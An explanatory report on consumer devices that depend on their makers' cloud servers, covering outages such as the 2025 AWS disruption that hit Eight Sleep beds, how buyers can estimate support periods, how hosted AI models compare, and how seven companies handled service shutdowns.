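# Cloud Shutdowns, Connected Devices and Dependence on Hosted AI Models

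## How a product comes to depend on its maker's servers

A cloud-dependent device is a physical product that needs its maker's servers for some or all of its functions. The device connects over the internet to these servers, which are computers in a data centre that the maker owns or rents. Some lamps, thermostats, door locks, robot vacuum cleaners and mattresses work this way. The buyer usually pays once, but the maker has to keep paying for servers, engineers and security work for as long as people use the product, and it may eventually stop. Hundreds of connected products have stopped working within a few years of purchase because the companies behind them closed or dropped support, according to *Your Smart Devices Don't Have to Die Young*, a set of recommendations from the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports.

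People who use an AI model over the internet depend on its provider in much the same way, and they possess even less of the product. This section starts with a lamp because it is an easier example.

### One command, from phone to lamp

When someone uses a phone app to turn a smart light bulb yellow, the command may go through a distant data centre. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing business, sells a service that handles such commands. AWS's *Simulating Device Shadow service communications* follows one through the system. The app and the bulb communicate only through a server, which keeps a "shadow" of the bulb, a short record that can hold both the colour the bulb last reported and the colour the owner wants. In the example, the bulb has reported grey. The app writes yellow into the record as the desired colour, and the server sends the bulb a message containing the difference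 between the two entries. The bulb changes colour and reports yellow, the server updates the record, and the app reads the record to show the owner the change.

A voice command also relies on a second company's servers. In Amazon's example for developers working with its voice assistant, Alexa, a customer asks to change the brightness of a kitchen light. Amazon's servers interpret the speech and create an instruction containing the light's name, the new brightness and proof of the customer's identity. They send it to a small program written by the lamp's maker, which passes it to the maker's own cloud, and that cloud sets the light. If the maker's cloud closes, the command fails even though Amazon's servers still work.

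Commands take this detour because a phone away from home normally cannot open a connection to a lamp behind a home router. The router uses network address translation, which lets every device in the house share one public internet address. *TORCHLIGHT* (2025), a study of attacks on connected devices, describes the cloud server as the go-between that solves this problem. It also notes that a phone on the home network can send commands straight to the device. Operating a device over the owner's own network, without the maker's servers, is called local control. The maker decides before the sale whether a device accepts local commands. Both routes are in ordinary use. *RASC* (2026), a paper on programming smart homes, sorts today's devices partly by whether they communicate through the vendor's cloud or locally, and Amazon's documentation offers a local route to Alexa for devices that support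 Matter, an industry standard.

### Where the path can break

A connected product first depends on its maker's servers for login. When a customer links a lamp to Alexa, the maker's authorisation server issues an access token, a string of characters that grants permission to use the account, and Amazon attaches it to every later instruction. Without the authorisation server, nobody can link a new lamp, and existing links fail as their tokens expire. The product also depends on a message relay, the server that holds the shadow in the AWS example. If that server shuts down, commands sent from the app have no server to receive them.

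The phone app is a weak point because it is often the only way to control the product. *When Apps Outlive Vendors* (Kang, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) counts 61,500 Android companion apps for connected devices that had either disappeared from Google's app store by March 2025 or gone two years without an update. Of these, 54,886 had disappeared, so an owner who buys a new phone can no longer install them from the store. The total is too high, because when the researchers checked 100 of their software's classifications by hand, a third were not companion apps. That would put the real number nearer 40,000.

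Some products also need a licence check, in which a server confirms that the account has paid before it enables a function. Eight Sleep sells the Pod, a mattress system that heats and cools the sleeper. According to a wiki run by the repair business Rossmann Group, Eight Sleep began requiring a subscription for sleep tracking, automatic temperature changes and scheduling in February 2023, leaving only manual temperature control free. Slashdot's *Smart Beds Malfunctioned During AWS Outage* (2025), which summarises a press report, instead says that temperature control itself needs a subscription of $199 to $399 a year. On either account, buying the bed does not guarantee which functions it will perform next year.

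Security certificates can stop a device from working even when every company involved is still in business. A certificate is a digital credential, with an expiry date, that devices and servers use to prove their identities to each other. *Large-Scale Security Analysis of Real-World Backend Deployments Speaking IoT-Focused Protocols* (2024), a study of servers for Internet of Things (IoT) devices, describes how a device with an old certificate may no longer recognise its maker's valid server, in which case it cannot connect to download the new certificate. In the study, 26 of 85 server certificates did not match the server's name, which suggests, according to the paper, that many devices either check certificates badly or rely on a fixed stored copy, which can lock them out in this way.

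A device that stops receiving software updates can still respond to commands, but its security holes stay open, and in time its old software may no longer work with a new phone or a changed server.

The remaining form of dependence is remote computing. A smart speaker picks up the words "turn on the lamp" and sends them to a data centre to be interpreted. *Towards Energy-Efficient and Low-Latency Voice-Controlled Smart Homes* (2025) notes that voice recognition of this kind, such as Alexa's, is unusable whenever the network or the cloud fails. Local control alone does not solve this problem. If a relay is lost, a phone can send the "on" command over the home network instead, but someone still has to supply a computer and a program that can recognise speech.

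### Four outcomes for the owner

Which of these points a maker withdraws, and what the device can do without them, decides what the owner has afterwards.

A device is bricked when its hardware is intact but none of its functions work. This happened to the Revolv smart-home hub after its owner, Nest, closed the service in 2016. A device is degraded when it still works but has lost functions it had when sold. Neato's robot vacuums still clean when someone starts them by hand, but without the company's servers they lose room zones, schedules and the app, according to *A Cloudy Future*, from the repair-rights newsletter Fight to Repair. A device may also keep its functions but require a new fee to use them. *A smart home hub sold once for a flat fee* (Rojas, 2026) reports that 38,000 households had bought the Futurehome hub for a single payment, and that it cost $117 a year after its maker went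 bankrupt.

The fourth outcome, a device that keeps running without security updates, is the one an owner is least likely to notice. Kang and colleagues describe an app for smart plugs and household appliances that first appeared in April 2019 and received its last update a year later. It had more than 5,000 installations. Nobody announced its end, and the appliances still send data to the addresses written into the app. The app contains a software library with a critical flaw, although a fix had been available since July 2019, nine months before the app's last update.

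The researchers also describe what could happen if a vendor's internet addresses lapsed. A stranger could register the old address, obtain a valid certificate for it and receive what the app sends: when the plugs switch on and off, whether the front door is locked, where the house is and who else lives there. The researchers measured the apps' exposure and do not report a burglary planned this way. They found that 73.6% of the apps relied on libraries with published vulnerabilities, and that every app contained at least one address that was unreachable, had changed hands or was on a blocklist.

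### Shutdowns, outages and faults

All four outcomes follow from a shutdown, in which the maker permanently ends the service, by choice or because it has run out of money. For example, Belkin closed its Wemo service, and Google ended support for early Nest thermostats. In an outage, the service fails temporarily. In a fault, the device or its software breaks while the maker and its servers keep operating. The owner of a dead product may not be able to tell which has happened, but the three call for different responses: waiting out an outage, claiming a repair or replacement for a fault, and finding another way to run the device after a shutdown.

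The same design exposes an owner to both outages and shutdowns. *IDIoT* (2017), a paper on securing connected devices, repeats advice from an earlier study of smart locks that critical functions should not rely on the cloud, because a server may crash or a company may go out of business.

The best-known recent outage, which affected internet-connected beds, began in DynamoDB, a database service run by AWS. Other programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in the domain name system, the internet's directory. On the night of 19 October 2025, two copies of the program that maintains this address interfered with each other. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, a delayed copy overwrote the current entry with an old one, and the other copy then deleted the old entry as out of date. This left the address blank, and the automatic system could not repair it.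 Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but failures had already spread to other AWS services, and the whole event lasted from 11:48 p.m. to 2:20 p.m. the next day, Pacific time.

An AWS outage began to disrupt Eight Sleep's smart beds at about three in the morning in the eastern United States. 404 Media's *The AWS Outage Bricked People’s $2,700 Smartbeds* reported that some customers' beds were heating at full power, others were stuck in a sitting position, and one woman unplugged hers. Fight to Repair credited 404 Media for the story but mistakenly named a different manufacturer, Sleep Number. 404 Media had named Eight Sleep, whose chief executive, Matteo Franceschetti, apologised to users on 20 October, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Smart bed company reveals new outage mode after AWS crash* (2025). The beds were not "bricked" as this report defines the word, because they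 all worked again by Monday evening, according to Slashdot's summary.

Eight Sleep then added a Backup Mode that works without its servers. The company's *Making the Pod outage-proof* describes how the phone app controls the bed over Bluetooth, a short-range radio link. The owner can turn the Pod on and off, set the temperature, silence an alarm and lower the base, so an outage no longer leaves the bed stuck upright. Scheduled heating does not start, and the owner cannot save a new alarm. The feature that adjusts temperature to the phases of sleep also stops, because it relies on the company's servers for computation.

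Whether Backup Mode would help after a shutdown is less clear. Eight Sleep's incident team turns the mode on for affected beds when the cloud fails, and a closed company would have no such team. The engineers also describe a trigger, planned for a second release, that turns the mode on automatically when a bed has been without Wi-Fi for five minutes. An owner could perhaps use that to keep a bed warm after a shutdown, but the company designed the mode to hold data until its servers return and doesn't promise that it will do more.

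A fault can look worse than a shutdown at first but end better. In July 2026 a software update disabled Philips Hue Bridge Pro units, the hubs that control a household's Hue lamps. Chen (2026), in *Philips offers free replacements after update bricked smart lighting hubs*, reported that a newer update should prevent further failures, and Blake (2026), in *‘A big company actually making good’*, described users as impressed by the offer of free hardware. On 1 December 2026 Dent (2026), in *Eight Sleep is replacing older smart bed hubs*, reported that the company was replacing hubs after a "mass bricking" incident. Whatever the cause, this incident differed from the October outage, which ended without new hardware, and from a shutdown, because Eight Sleep could still supply replacements, which a bankrupt maker could not have done.

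### Hosted AI models

The kind of AI model behind a chatbot consists mainly of parameters, often many billions of numbers that its developer sets by training it on large amounts of data. A computer produces an answer by using those numbers in calculations on the user's text. A hosted AI model's parameters stay on a provider's computers, and users reach the model over the internet. Programs reach it through an API (application programming interface), the agreed form in which one program sends requests to another. A typical request contains some text, the name of the model and a key that identifies the paying account, and the provider's computers send back the model's output.

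An open-weight model is one whose parameters, also called weights, anyone can download and run on their own computer. The downloaded model needs no login or relay, and it keeps working if its developer closes. The user has to maintain it and provide powerful enough hardware, which is expensive for the largest models. Many people instead use open-weight models through a hosting company. They depend on that company from day to day, but another host can run the same model, or they can run it themselves.

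A hosted model whose provider keeps the parameters private is the extreme case of the dependence described above. Without its servers, a smart lamp may still work from the wall switch, and Eight Sleep's mattress can still be slept on. Even the owners of Moxie, a children's robot that relied on a remote language model for conversation, still had a body with motors, a microphone and a screen. The user of a hosted model has a key, some saved questions and answers, and perhaps a lot of software written around the model, but none of these can produce another answer. The key serves as both login and licence check, the API is the relay, and the remote computing is the entire product. The provider updates the model on its own machines, and the user cannot decline the updates. A Bluetooth link like Eight Sleep's is impossible because there is no device at the user's end for it to control.

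A customer who depends entirely on a hosted AI model may still lose less in a shutdown than the owner of a $2,700 connected bed. The customer pays by the request, so has no expensive hardware to discard, and can often send the same text to a competitor's model within the hour. That model will answer differently, though, and software built around the old answers may not work with the new ones.

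## Judging before purchase how long a connected product will work

Connected products cost more than ordinary ones. In a 2025 survey of more than 100 industry executives, the market research firm Parks Associates put the difference at 21% to 70%, with an average of 44%. *How Long Do Samsung Smart Appliances Get Software Support?* (Garland, 2026) compares refrigerators at the American chain Best Buy, where the cheapest 24-inch-wide model cost about $500 and the cheapest smart one of that width, with slightly more room inside, cost almost $800. Most of the extra $300 pays for functions that rely on software and often on servers, so the value of that money depends on how long the maker keeps those functions running.

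Before paying, a buyer can try to estimate how long a connected product will work. The buyer can check, in order, whether the maker promises support until a stated date, what the product does without an internet connection, whether it has local control or supports an open standard such as Matter, which functions need a subscription, and who would run the servers if the maker failed.

### Finding a dated promise

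A support period is the time for which a maker promises updates and service. Shoppers usually can't find one, according to *Smart Device Makers' Failure to Provide Updates May Leave You Smarting* (2024), a staff study by the Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency. In September and October 2024, the staff acted as shoppers for 184 products in 64 categories, from light bulbs to hearing aids. For each product, they spent up to three minutes on the maker's web page, then up to three more on Google. They found no support period or end date on 163 of the pages (88.6%). On Google, they found an answer for 60 products, including 43 with none on the maker's page. Both searches failed for 120 products, about 65%.

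Some of the answers were useless. Two product pages offered "lifetime" support, but the staff found elsewhere on the makers' sites that support for one device would end in 2028 and that security updates for the other had stopped in 2021. Google's AI summary gave one device's battery life, "3-6 months", as the length of time it would receive updates.

The staff took many of the products from magazines' lists of recommended devices, so the 89% is not an estimate for everything on sale. They also did not open manuals, warranties or licence agreements, which might have contained a promise of support. Consumer Reports searched more thoroughly for *When Will Your Smart Appliance Turn Dumb?* (2024), reading the public documents of 21 large-appliance brands and emailing each one. Of the 19 brands that made smart appliances, only three gave a support period. GE's was two years from purchase or five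 years from the model's launch, whichever is longer, and customers had to download GE's app and open its licence agreement to read it. Kenmore replied that it had "no plans to discontinue any of the functions at this time", which does not rule out discontinuing them later.

Buyers outside Britain can check a maker's British website for a support period, because UK law has required makers to publish one since April 2024. Within days of the change, the British consumer organisation Which? checked 128 brands and reported in *How long will your smart tech last?* that 59% had a clear policy, 18% had an unclear one and 23% had none that it could find. Samsung and LG guaranteed five years of support from launch for their smart refrigerators. In September 2024, Consumer Reports found nothing from LG about support in the United States and at most a vague statement from Samsung. A British promise may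 not bind the company elsewhere, but it gives buyers some idea of the company's plans for similar models.

The start date of a support period matters as much as its length. Which? found that Epson counted seven years from the purchase of a printer, while Brother promised at least five years from the date it stopped selling a model. In September 2025 Samsung promised software updates for "up to" seven years on Wi-Fi appliances launched in 2024 or later. According to the footnotes, the period starts when the model is first launched anywhere, and the promise excludes updates that the appliance's memory or chip cannot handle. Someone who buys a new appliance four years after the model's launch therefore gets three years of updates at most. FTC staff found that the launch date can be hard to find. Which? also noticed that shops were still selling Google's Nest Protect smoke alarm in 2024, although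 its guaranteed support had ended in June 2020. Google said that it was still supplying critical security updates.

A manufacturer that promises updates does not necessarily promise to keep its servers running. In *The Hidden Lifespan of Smart Devices*, Consumer Reports argues that a guaranteed period should cover both security updates and the cloud resources a product needs to work. If a manufacturer promises only updates, the buyer still doesn't know how long the app will connect to the device.

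Many buyers do not know to check how long a connected product will be supported. Consumer Reports' *American Experiences Survey* (2024) covered 2,130 American adults between 6 and 16 December 2024. Among owners of smart devices, 43% said they had not known at their last purchase that the product might lose software support, and 35% said they had known. Among people whose device had already lost support, 40% first found out when it stopped working, and 39% from a manufacturer's notice.

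In the same survey, 72% of owners said the law should require makers to disclose how long they will support a product's software, and 3% said it should not. Another 13% preferred to leave disclosure voluntary but would think better of a company that offered it. The question did not mention cost, which may have made a requirement more attractive. Among owners of a smart refrigerator, washing machine or other large appliance, 52% expected at least six years of software support, more than GE guaranteed to buyers of a newly launched model.

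### Disconnecting the internet

Whether a product is useful without the internet depends first on what it is for. *Long-Term Risks of IoT Devices* (Buchmann, 2026) examines refrigerators from Bosch, Samsung and LG and lists eight uses, including cooling, looking inside by camera, keeping shopping lists and playing music. Only cooling worked without a network, a second device or an outside company. Even cooling carried some risk, because changing the temperature might depend on systems outside the owner's control. It therefore helps to check before buying that the refrigerator itself has temperature controls.

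Consumer Reports points out in *Hey Siri, Are You a Zombie?* that an oven should still heat food offline. A smart speaker loses its assistant when offline, and a television loses its streaming services. In the December survey, 43% of smart-speaker owners expected their speakers to remain useful after software support ended. That is probably too hopeful, since Consumer Reports advises people to disconnect unsupported devices from the internet.

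Whether a bulb, camera or vacuum can work without its cloud service varies by model. *Is Your Kettle Smarter Than a Hacker?* (2024), a security study, tested 41 consumer devices and found that 22 did not communicate with their apps over the home network. One of these, a Govee light strip, accepted local commands from other software. The other 21, about half the sample, failed to meet a guideline from the European Union's cybersecurity agency that a device should keep working if its cloud service fails.

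Some makers say on their websites whether a product works without the internet. IKEA's *What happens if my internet goes down with Matter?* explains that its smart-home hubs must be connected to a router but need no internet connection. If the maker doesn't say, a buyer can test the product at home before the return period ends by unplugging the router's internet line while leaving the router on, switching off the phone's mobile data, and trying each function. The buyer can then restart the product and repeat the test, because some devices check for an internet connection only when they start.

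### Local control and Matter

The Matter logo on a box is a good sign. The first version of the standard came out in October 2022 with backing from Amazon, Apple and Google. *Matter Retail Education Presentation* (2023), training material for shops from the Connectivity Standards Alliance, which manages the standard, advertises local connections that still work when the internet is down. The documentation for Home Assistant, an open-source program that runs a smart home from the owner's computer, goes further and states that Matter products "always allow local control".

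At least one Matter product, however, appears to need internet access for its smart functions. In a discussion on Home Assistant's forum, *Nest thermostat + matter = local hvac control?*, a user describes connecting a 2020 Nest thermostat through Matter and then blocking its internet access. When the thermostat started up and found no connection, it switched off all its smart functions, including Matter, but still worked as an ordinary thermostat. This was one person's test of one model, but it suggests that buyers can't rely on the Matter logo alone to tell whether a product's smart functions will work offline.

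Devices that use the older standards Zigbee and Z-Wave can also work without the internet, according to Home Assistant. Local control is most valuable when a company disappears without warning, as the American smart-home firm Insteon did in April 2022. Its app, voice control and customers' automations stopped working, but the devices still communicated locally, so Home Assistant could control them through the Insteon hub customers already owned.

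### Subscriptions and the company behind the servers

Subscriptions are common, especially for cameras. Parks Associates reports in *New white paper evaluates paths to profitability in the consumer IoT market* that 71% of video doorbell owners and 66% of smart camera owners pay a recurring fee. Before buying, it helps to find out what the product does without a subscription. A camera that still shows live video but stores no recordings may be good enough, but one that shows nothing is not.

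A subscription fee makes a product more expensive but may help it last longer. Parks Associates notes that subscriptions can be critical for covering the continuing cost of servers and support. Futurehome, which sold its hub for a single payment, went bankrupt. However, a company that collects subscription fees can still fail.

The company that runs a product's servers may not be the one on the label. Vissani, an appliance brand that the American chain Home Depot sells, introduced a connected freezer in September 2024. The freezer uses Home Depot's Hubspace app, which comes from a third company, Afero. Consumer Reports found that Afero promised at least two years of support from a product's launch and, if the manufacturer allowed it, a year's notice before support ended. Neither Vissani's policies nor Hubspace's mentioned these promises, so a shopper would have had to know Afero's name to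 find them.

The buyer should also look for signs that the maker is in trouble. When iRobot, which makes Roomba vacuums, was running out of money, Consumer Reports warned that the robots might lose many of their functions or stop working unless the company found a buyer willing to support the app and cloud service. Such news is easy to find for a famous brand, but for an obscure one, the date of the app's last update is a useful substitute. Kang and colleagues found 6,614 apps still available on Google Play after two years without an update, or about 4,400 after allowing for misclassified ones.

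### Cost per supported year

To compare products, a buyer can divide the price by the number of supported years left on the day of purchase, then add any yearly fee. Spotify's $90 Car Thing, a music player for cars, lasted less than three years before the company disabled it, so it cost its owners over $30 a year. A $249 thermostat with 14 years of support, about what the first Nest model received between 2011 and 2025, costs about $18 a year. A late buyer gets a much worse deal at the same price:

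| Purchase | Supported years left | Cost per supported year |
|---|---|---|
| $90 device at launch | under 3 | over $30 |
| $249 device at launch | 14 | $18 |
| $249 device, 10 years after launch | 4 | $62 |
| $249 device, 12 years after launch | 2 | $125 |

Someone who buys ten years after launch would have to pay no more than about $71 to match the original buyer's cost of $18 a year. Paying half price at that point works out at $31 a year, about as poor value as the Car Thing.

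This calculation assumes that a product is worthless once support ends. That is true of a device its maker has bricked, but it undervalues a refrigerator that still cools. For an appliance, it is fairer to divide only the extra price of the smart version by the years of support. In Garland's example, $300 spread over seven years is about $43 a year. Someone who buys four years after launch has three supported years left and pays $100 for each.

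A buyer can't know how many years a product will work until it stops working, so they have to use the promised minimum. If there is no promise, the length of the warranty is a cautious guess. With a one-year warranty, the $249 device costs $249 per supported year, and service beyond that year isn't guaranteed.

### What a promise is worth

A promise on a public web page is better than one in an email. Regulators such as the FTC consider public statements legally binding, according to Consumer Reports, whereas a company representative's email may not be reliable. A buyer should save a dated copy of the page, since the company can edit it later.

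Large companies have sometimes supported products for longer than they promised. In a 2026 letter to the California Senate supporting a disclosure bill, Consumer Reports noted that Apple, Amazon and Signify, which makes Philips Hue lamps, had published support periods and later extended them. These companies could afford the extensions and had reputations to protect. The servers for Neato's vacuums, however, closed before the date customers had been promised.

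A bankrupt maker may have no staff to keep its promise of support and no money to compensate customers. If a new company offers ten years of support but may not survive for three, dividing the price by ten makes the yearly cost look much too low. It is safer to pay only for the functions that work without an internet connection and to treat the rest as a bonus that may end at any time.

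## Closing a device's cloud service

A company that ends the service behind a connected product has to decide when to stop selling the product, how much notice to give and whether to refund buyers. It also has to decide whether the device will work without its servers, whether to publish the information that other people need to control it, and what to do with the stored data. Doing any of this well takes money or staff time, but an owner can lose the whole price of the product if the company does it badly.

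Companies made these decisions very differently in seven closures between 2022 and 2026. Insteon's smart-home hubs lost their servers in April 2022, and Amazon's Halo health trackers stopped working in 2023. Neato's robot vacuums and the first two generations of Google's Nest thermostat lost service in late 2025. Belkin's Wemo plugs and switches, Amazon's oldest Kindle e-readers and Bose's SoundTouch speakers followed in the first five months of 2026.

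### When to stop selling

A vendor that stops selling early gives up the income from its remaining stock, but saves customers from paying full price for a product that will soon stop working. Insteon was still selling its products four days after its servers stopped on 14 April 2022, and its status page still showed "All Services Online", according to Fierce Electronics' *Insteon IoT users ghosted, upset over apparent shutdown*. Amazon removed the Halo trackers from its shop when it announced their closure, as Android Central's *Amazon axes its controversial Halo health division, stops selling trackers* reported. Amazon lost about three months of sales, but avoided selling more trackers that would stop working that summer.

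A company can also stop selling a device but keep its servers running. Roku, which makes television streaming devices, did this when it left the smart-home business, according to *Media Streaming Giant Roku Exits the Smart Home Market*. It promised to continue support and services for now, which is better than a shutdown but leaves owners without an end date. A reasonable minimum would be to keep the service running until the last buyer's warranty expires.

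Second-hand sales are harder for a vendor to stop. When the German company Gigaset closed its smart-home servers in 2024, the devices stopped working entirely. *A Giga-Sunset For Gigaset IoT Devices* (Voronova, 2024) showed eBay listings that still offered them. An email to registered owners doesn't reach someone shopping on eBay, so a company closing a service also needs to post a public notice.

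Outsiders often cannot tell how recently people bought a product. Belkin published the month in which it last sold each Wemo model, but Google, Amazon and Bose gave launch years in their closure announcements. Launch years overstate how long the last buyers have owned their products. Amazon told Kindle owners that support was ending 14 to 18 years after launch, but someone may have bought a model launched in 2012 in 2013 or later.

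### How much notice to give

During a notice period, the vendor pays for servers, security work and customer support while earning little or nothing from the product. None of the six companies behind these closures published this cost, but the price of Insteon's revived service gives a rough guide. Insteon (2022) announced that a group of its users had bought the company in June 2022 and brought the hubs back online. The revived service costs $39.95 a year, according to GearBrain, so six months costs a household about $20. That price is not the same as the vendor's cost, and a service costs more per user when few users are left. Even so, $20 is much less than the $280 price of a new Nest thermostat.

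Owners need time to save their data, change their settings and choose a replacement. According to Hadero (2023), in *You’ll get a refund if you bought an Amazon Halo device*, Amazon told Halo customers about the closure on 26 April 2023, 96 days before support ended. Google announced on 25 April 2025 that it would stop supporting its early Nest thermostats, as Android Central's *Google is dropping support for the first two generations of Nest* (2025) reported. Support ended 183 days later, on 25 October, so owners in cold climates had the summer to replace their thermostats.

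Owners of older Kindles had about six weeks to prepare for a cutoff on 20 May 2026, after which nobody could download previously bought books to these devices. On 8 April, Stuff (2026) reported that one owner had received Amazon's email about the cutoff, but that some people with even older models had not. An owner who missed the email lost the chance to download their books beforehand. For newer Kindles, Amazon publishes the end date of security updates well ahead. In *Is your old Kindle still getting updates?*, Terence (2026) reports that tenth-generation models will receive them until 31 December 2026 and new models through 2030.

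A long notice period helps only owners who hear about it, and many in Consumer Reports' survey had heard nothing before their device stopped working. Belkin emailed Wemo customers at the start of the notice period and, according to 9to5Mac (2026), sent a final reminder a week before the closure.

Insteon gave its customers no notice before its servers stopped. Stacey on IoT reported that the company emailed its explanation the following Thursday, a week later.

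### Refunds, discounts and replacements

A refund is probably the most expensive of these decisions for a vendor that has sold many devices recently, and its cost depends on how far back the refunds go. Amazon automatically gave full refunds for Halo devices bought in the 12 months before the announcement, returned unused subscription fees and stopped charging monthly fees at once. The Halo Rise sleep tracker lost its cloud support after 11 months, according to the repair-guide publisher iFixit (2026), so every buyer fell within the refund period. Someone who had bought a Halo Band 13 months before the announcement got no refund for the device.

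Logitech shut down its Harmony Express remote control less than a year and a half after launch. The company offered owners of the $250 device either a refund or a different remote, according to iFixit.

A discount costs the vendor less, because the owner has to buy something to use it. In the United States, Google took $130 off a new Nest thermostat with a list price of $279.99, so an owner who accepted still paid $149.99. Halfacree reported in *Amazon Calls Time on Its Earliest Kindle Models* that Amazon offered Kindle owners 20% off a new Kindle and a $20 credit for e-books. These offers help people who wanted a new model anyway, but are worth nothing to an owner who does not want to depend on the same company again.

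Neato's parent company, Vorwerk, offered compensation only after the cloud service closed. In April 2026, about six months after announcing the closure, it promised a free Kobold VR7 robot vacuum to some Neato customers. According to Neato Robotics' *Vorwerk launches voluntary exchange program for Neato customers in Europe*, the offer was open only to customers in Europe who had used the cloud features and had bought their robot since May 2023, the month Neato itself closed.

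Refusing refunds can lead to legal costs. *Amazon Illegally 'Bricked' Older Kindle Models, Class Action Suit Claims* (DeRicco, 2026) describes a proposed class action filed against Amazon in July 2026. The plaintiff alleges that Amazon never told buyers it could remove a Kindle's core functions at any time, and that buyers would have paid much less or bought something else if they had known. Google has faced a similar suit over the Nest thermostats.

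The next closure may be easier for owners. MobileSyrup's *Ecobee to end Switch+ smart light switch features, offers compensation* (2026) reported in November that Ecobee would turn off the smart features of its Switch+ light switch in 2027 and compensate owners.

### Leaving a local mode

Bose first planned to close the SoundTouch service on 18 February 2026 and let the app stop working the same day, as heise online's *From smart to dumb* reported. The speakers had launched in 2013 at prices from $399 to $1,500, according to It's FOSS's *Bose SoundTouch End of Life Gets Less Painful With Public API Release*. Owners complained, and in January Bose said it had listened to them and moved the date to 6 May, according to *Bose Throws End-Of-Life SoundTouch Owners a Lifeline* (2026). It also built a version of the app that controls the speakers over the home network.

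This local mode required Bose to write and test one more version of the app and to keep it available for download. With it, owners can still set up a speaker, change the volume, skip a track and play music on several speakers at once. According to Bose, they lost the ability to browse music services in the app, Alexa commands, stereo pairing on one model, and presets (buttons that start a saved station or playlist). Owners can still play music through the speakers by cable, Bluetooth, Apple's AirPlay or Spotify's own app.

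Being able to set up a speaker again is especially valuable because people change their routers and move house. Owners of the old Kindles can't set them up again. They can read the books already on the device, and according to iFixit they can load others by cable after converting the files with separate software. But if an owner resets one of these Kindles or removes it from an Amazon account, it can't be registered again and stops working. Amazon could have prevented this with a final update that let a reset Kindle work without an account, although it would have had to write and test that update for devices up to 18 years old.

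Insteon's hubs had a similar weakness. In TinkerTry's *InsteOFF* (2022), the blogger Paul Braren reports that his lights kept turning on at sunset and off at midnight because the hub stored the schedules itself. He couldn't change the schedules without the app, and he warned other owners that a factory reset would erase them. He spent about $200 on a replacement hub and software to regain control of 17 devices.

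A local mode can also omit a safety function. Owners of the early Nest thermostats can still set the temperature and change the schedule on the device itself. But according to Google's *End of support for Nest Learning Thermostats (1st & 2nd gen)*, Nest Protect smoke alarms have disconnected from these thermostats and can no longer trigger their emergency shut-off. An owner who only checks that the heating works will not notice that the shut-off is gone.

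### Publishing the protocol

A device's protocol defines the messages it understands and their format. If a company publishes the protocol, other people can write software that controls the device. Publishing it is one part of control transfer, which means giving owners the information and permissions they need to run a device once support ends. For example, Bose published documentation for the SoundTouch API so that independent developers could make their own tools. The company had to prepare the documents and accept that other people's software would control its speakers, but it did not have to release its source code.

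Releasing the code itself is more work, because a company has to check that it owns every part and that none of it reveals secrets still in use. Vorwerk considered making parts of Neato's software open source but decided this was "not feasible at this point", according to TechYes' *Neato robovac cloud shutdown*. Neato customers needed more help than Bose customers. Some used other software in place of Neato's app, but that software also sent its commands through Neato's cloud, as Home Assistant's *Neato Botvac* explains, so it will stop working when the cloud shuts down.

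The audio company IConnectivity showed that releasing code can benefit owners. When it launched new configuration software for its products, it made the old software open source. According to iFixit, this led to continued support and the first iPad version.

A company that wants to give customers its source code has to do so while it can still pay its debts. Stacey on IoT pointed out that once SmartLabs, Insteon's parent, had failed, its source code was one of the few assets it could sell to repay creditors. Giving the code to customers would have left less money for those creditors.

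### What to do with stored data

Owners need a way to download their data from the vendor and a date by which the vendor will delete its own copy. Both cost the vendor less than a refund, and deletion also ends the vendor's risk of a later leak.

Amazon let Halo users download their health data from the app until the service closed and said it would delete the rest after 1 August 2023. Users had to save images from the body scanner to their phones one at a time. Bose promised to delete SoundTouch usage data by 15 May 2026, nine days after the closure, and gave owners a form for requesting a copy first. Neato Robotics' *Announcement* (2025) cites the company's duty to protect customers' privacy and data as a reason for closing the cloud, but gives no deletion date and no way to download anything. Belkin's notice to Wemo owners does not mention stored data.

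The old Nest thermostats still send diagnostic logs to Google after the end of support, although they no longer receive security updates. An owner can disconnect the thermostat from Wi-Fi and lose little, since the app has stopped working.

### The seven closures compared

| Product and closure | Notice | Last sale | Refund or other offer | What still works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insteon hubs, April 2022 | None | Still on sale at closure | None announced | Switches and saved schedules; the app returned in June 2022 under new owners |
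| Amazon Halo, July 2023 | 96 days | April 2023 | Full refund for purchases in the previous 12 months | Nothing |
| Neato vacuums, late 2025 | Under 3 months, with no exact date | After May 2023 | None at first; a free new robot for some European buyers from April 2026 | Cleaning started by hand |
| First two Nest thermostat generations, October 2025 | 183 days | Not stated; launched 2011 to 2014 | $130 off a new model in the US | Temperature and schedules, set on the device |
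| Belkin Wemo, January 2026 | 205 days | November 2023 for the newest | "Partial refund" for units under warranty | Control through Apple HomeKit on 8 of 27 products, if set up in time |
| Kindles from 2012 or earlier, May 2026 | About 6 weeks | Not stated | 20% off a new Kindle and $20 for e-books | Reading books already on the device or loaded by cable |
| Bose SoundTouch, May 2026 | Over 6 months, after an extension | Not stated; launched 2013 | None announced | Most playback, and a local app |

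Longer notice did not mean more generous refunds. Among the shutdowns whose notice periods can be dated exactly, Belkin gave the longest notice but offered little money. Amazon gave Halo owners half as much notice and refunded every recent buyer in full.

### Wemo in detail

Belkin announced on 10 July 2025 that it would close the Wemo cloud service (MacRumors, *Belkin Ending Support for Most Wemo Devices*, 2025), and shut it on 31 January 2026. The closure covered 27 products, including plugs, light switches, heaters, a baby monitor and a slow cooker. Belkin had stopped selling the oldest in August 2015 and the newest, a small plug, in November 2023. Someone who bought that plug just before sales ended got about 26 months of cloud service.

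The 205 days mattered because owners could use them to keep some products working. Belkin's *Wemo Support Ending* marks eight of the 27 as compatible with HomeKit, Apple's system for controlling home devices without the maker's cloud. In July 2025, *Belkin shows tech firms getting too comfortable with bricking customers’ stuff* (Harding, 2025) had reported Belkin's figure as seven. Owners needed an Apple device and had to connect their products to HomeKit by 31 January, because Belkin allowed no new setup or reconfiguration after that date. A switch connected in time may still stop working if its owner later changes the Wi-Fi network and has to set it up again. Four other Wemo products, which work through HomeKit, were unaffected.

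Belkin's refund offer helped very few people. Belkin said that owners of devices still under warranty on 31 January 2026 "may be eligible for a partial refund". According to T3's *Belkin ends support for Wemo smart home devices*, claimants needed proof of purchase, and Belkin had not disclosed the amounts or agreed to process any claim before the closing date. By January 2026, Belkin had removed the word "partial" from its notice, but still said only that owners "may be eligible" for "a refund".

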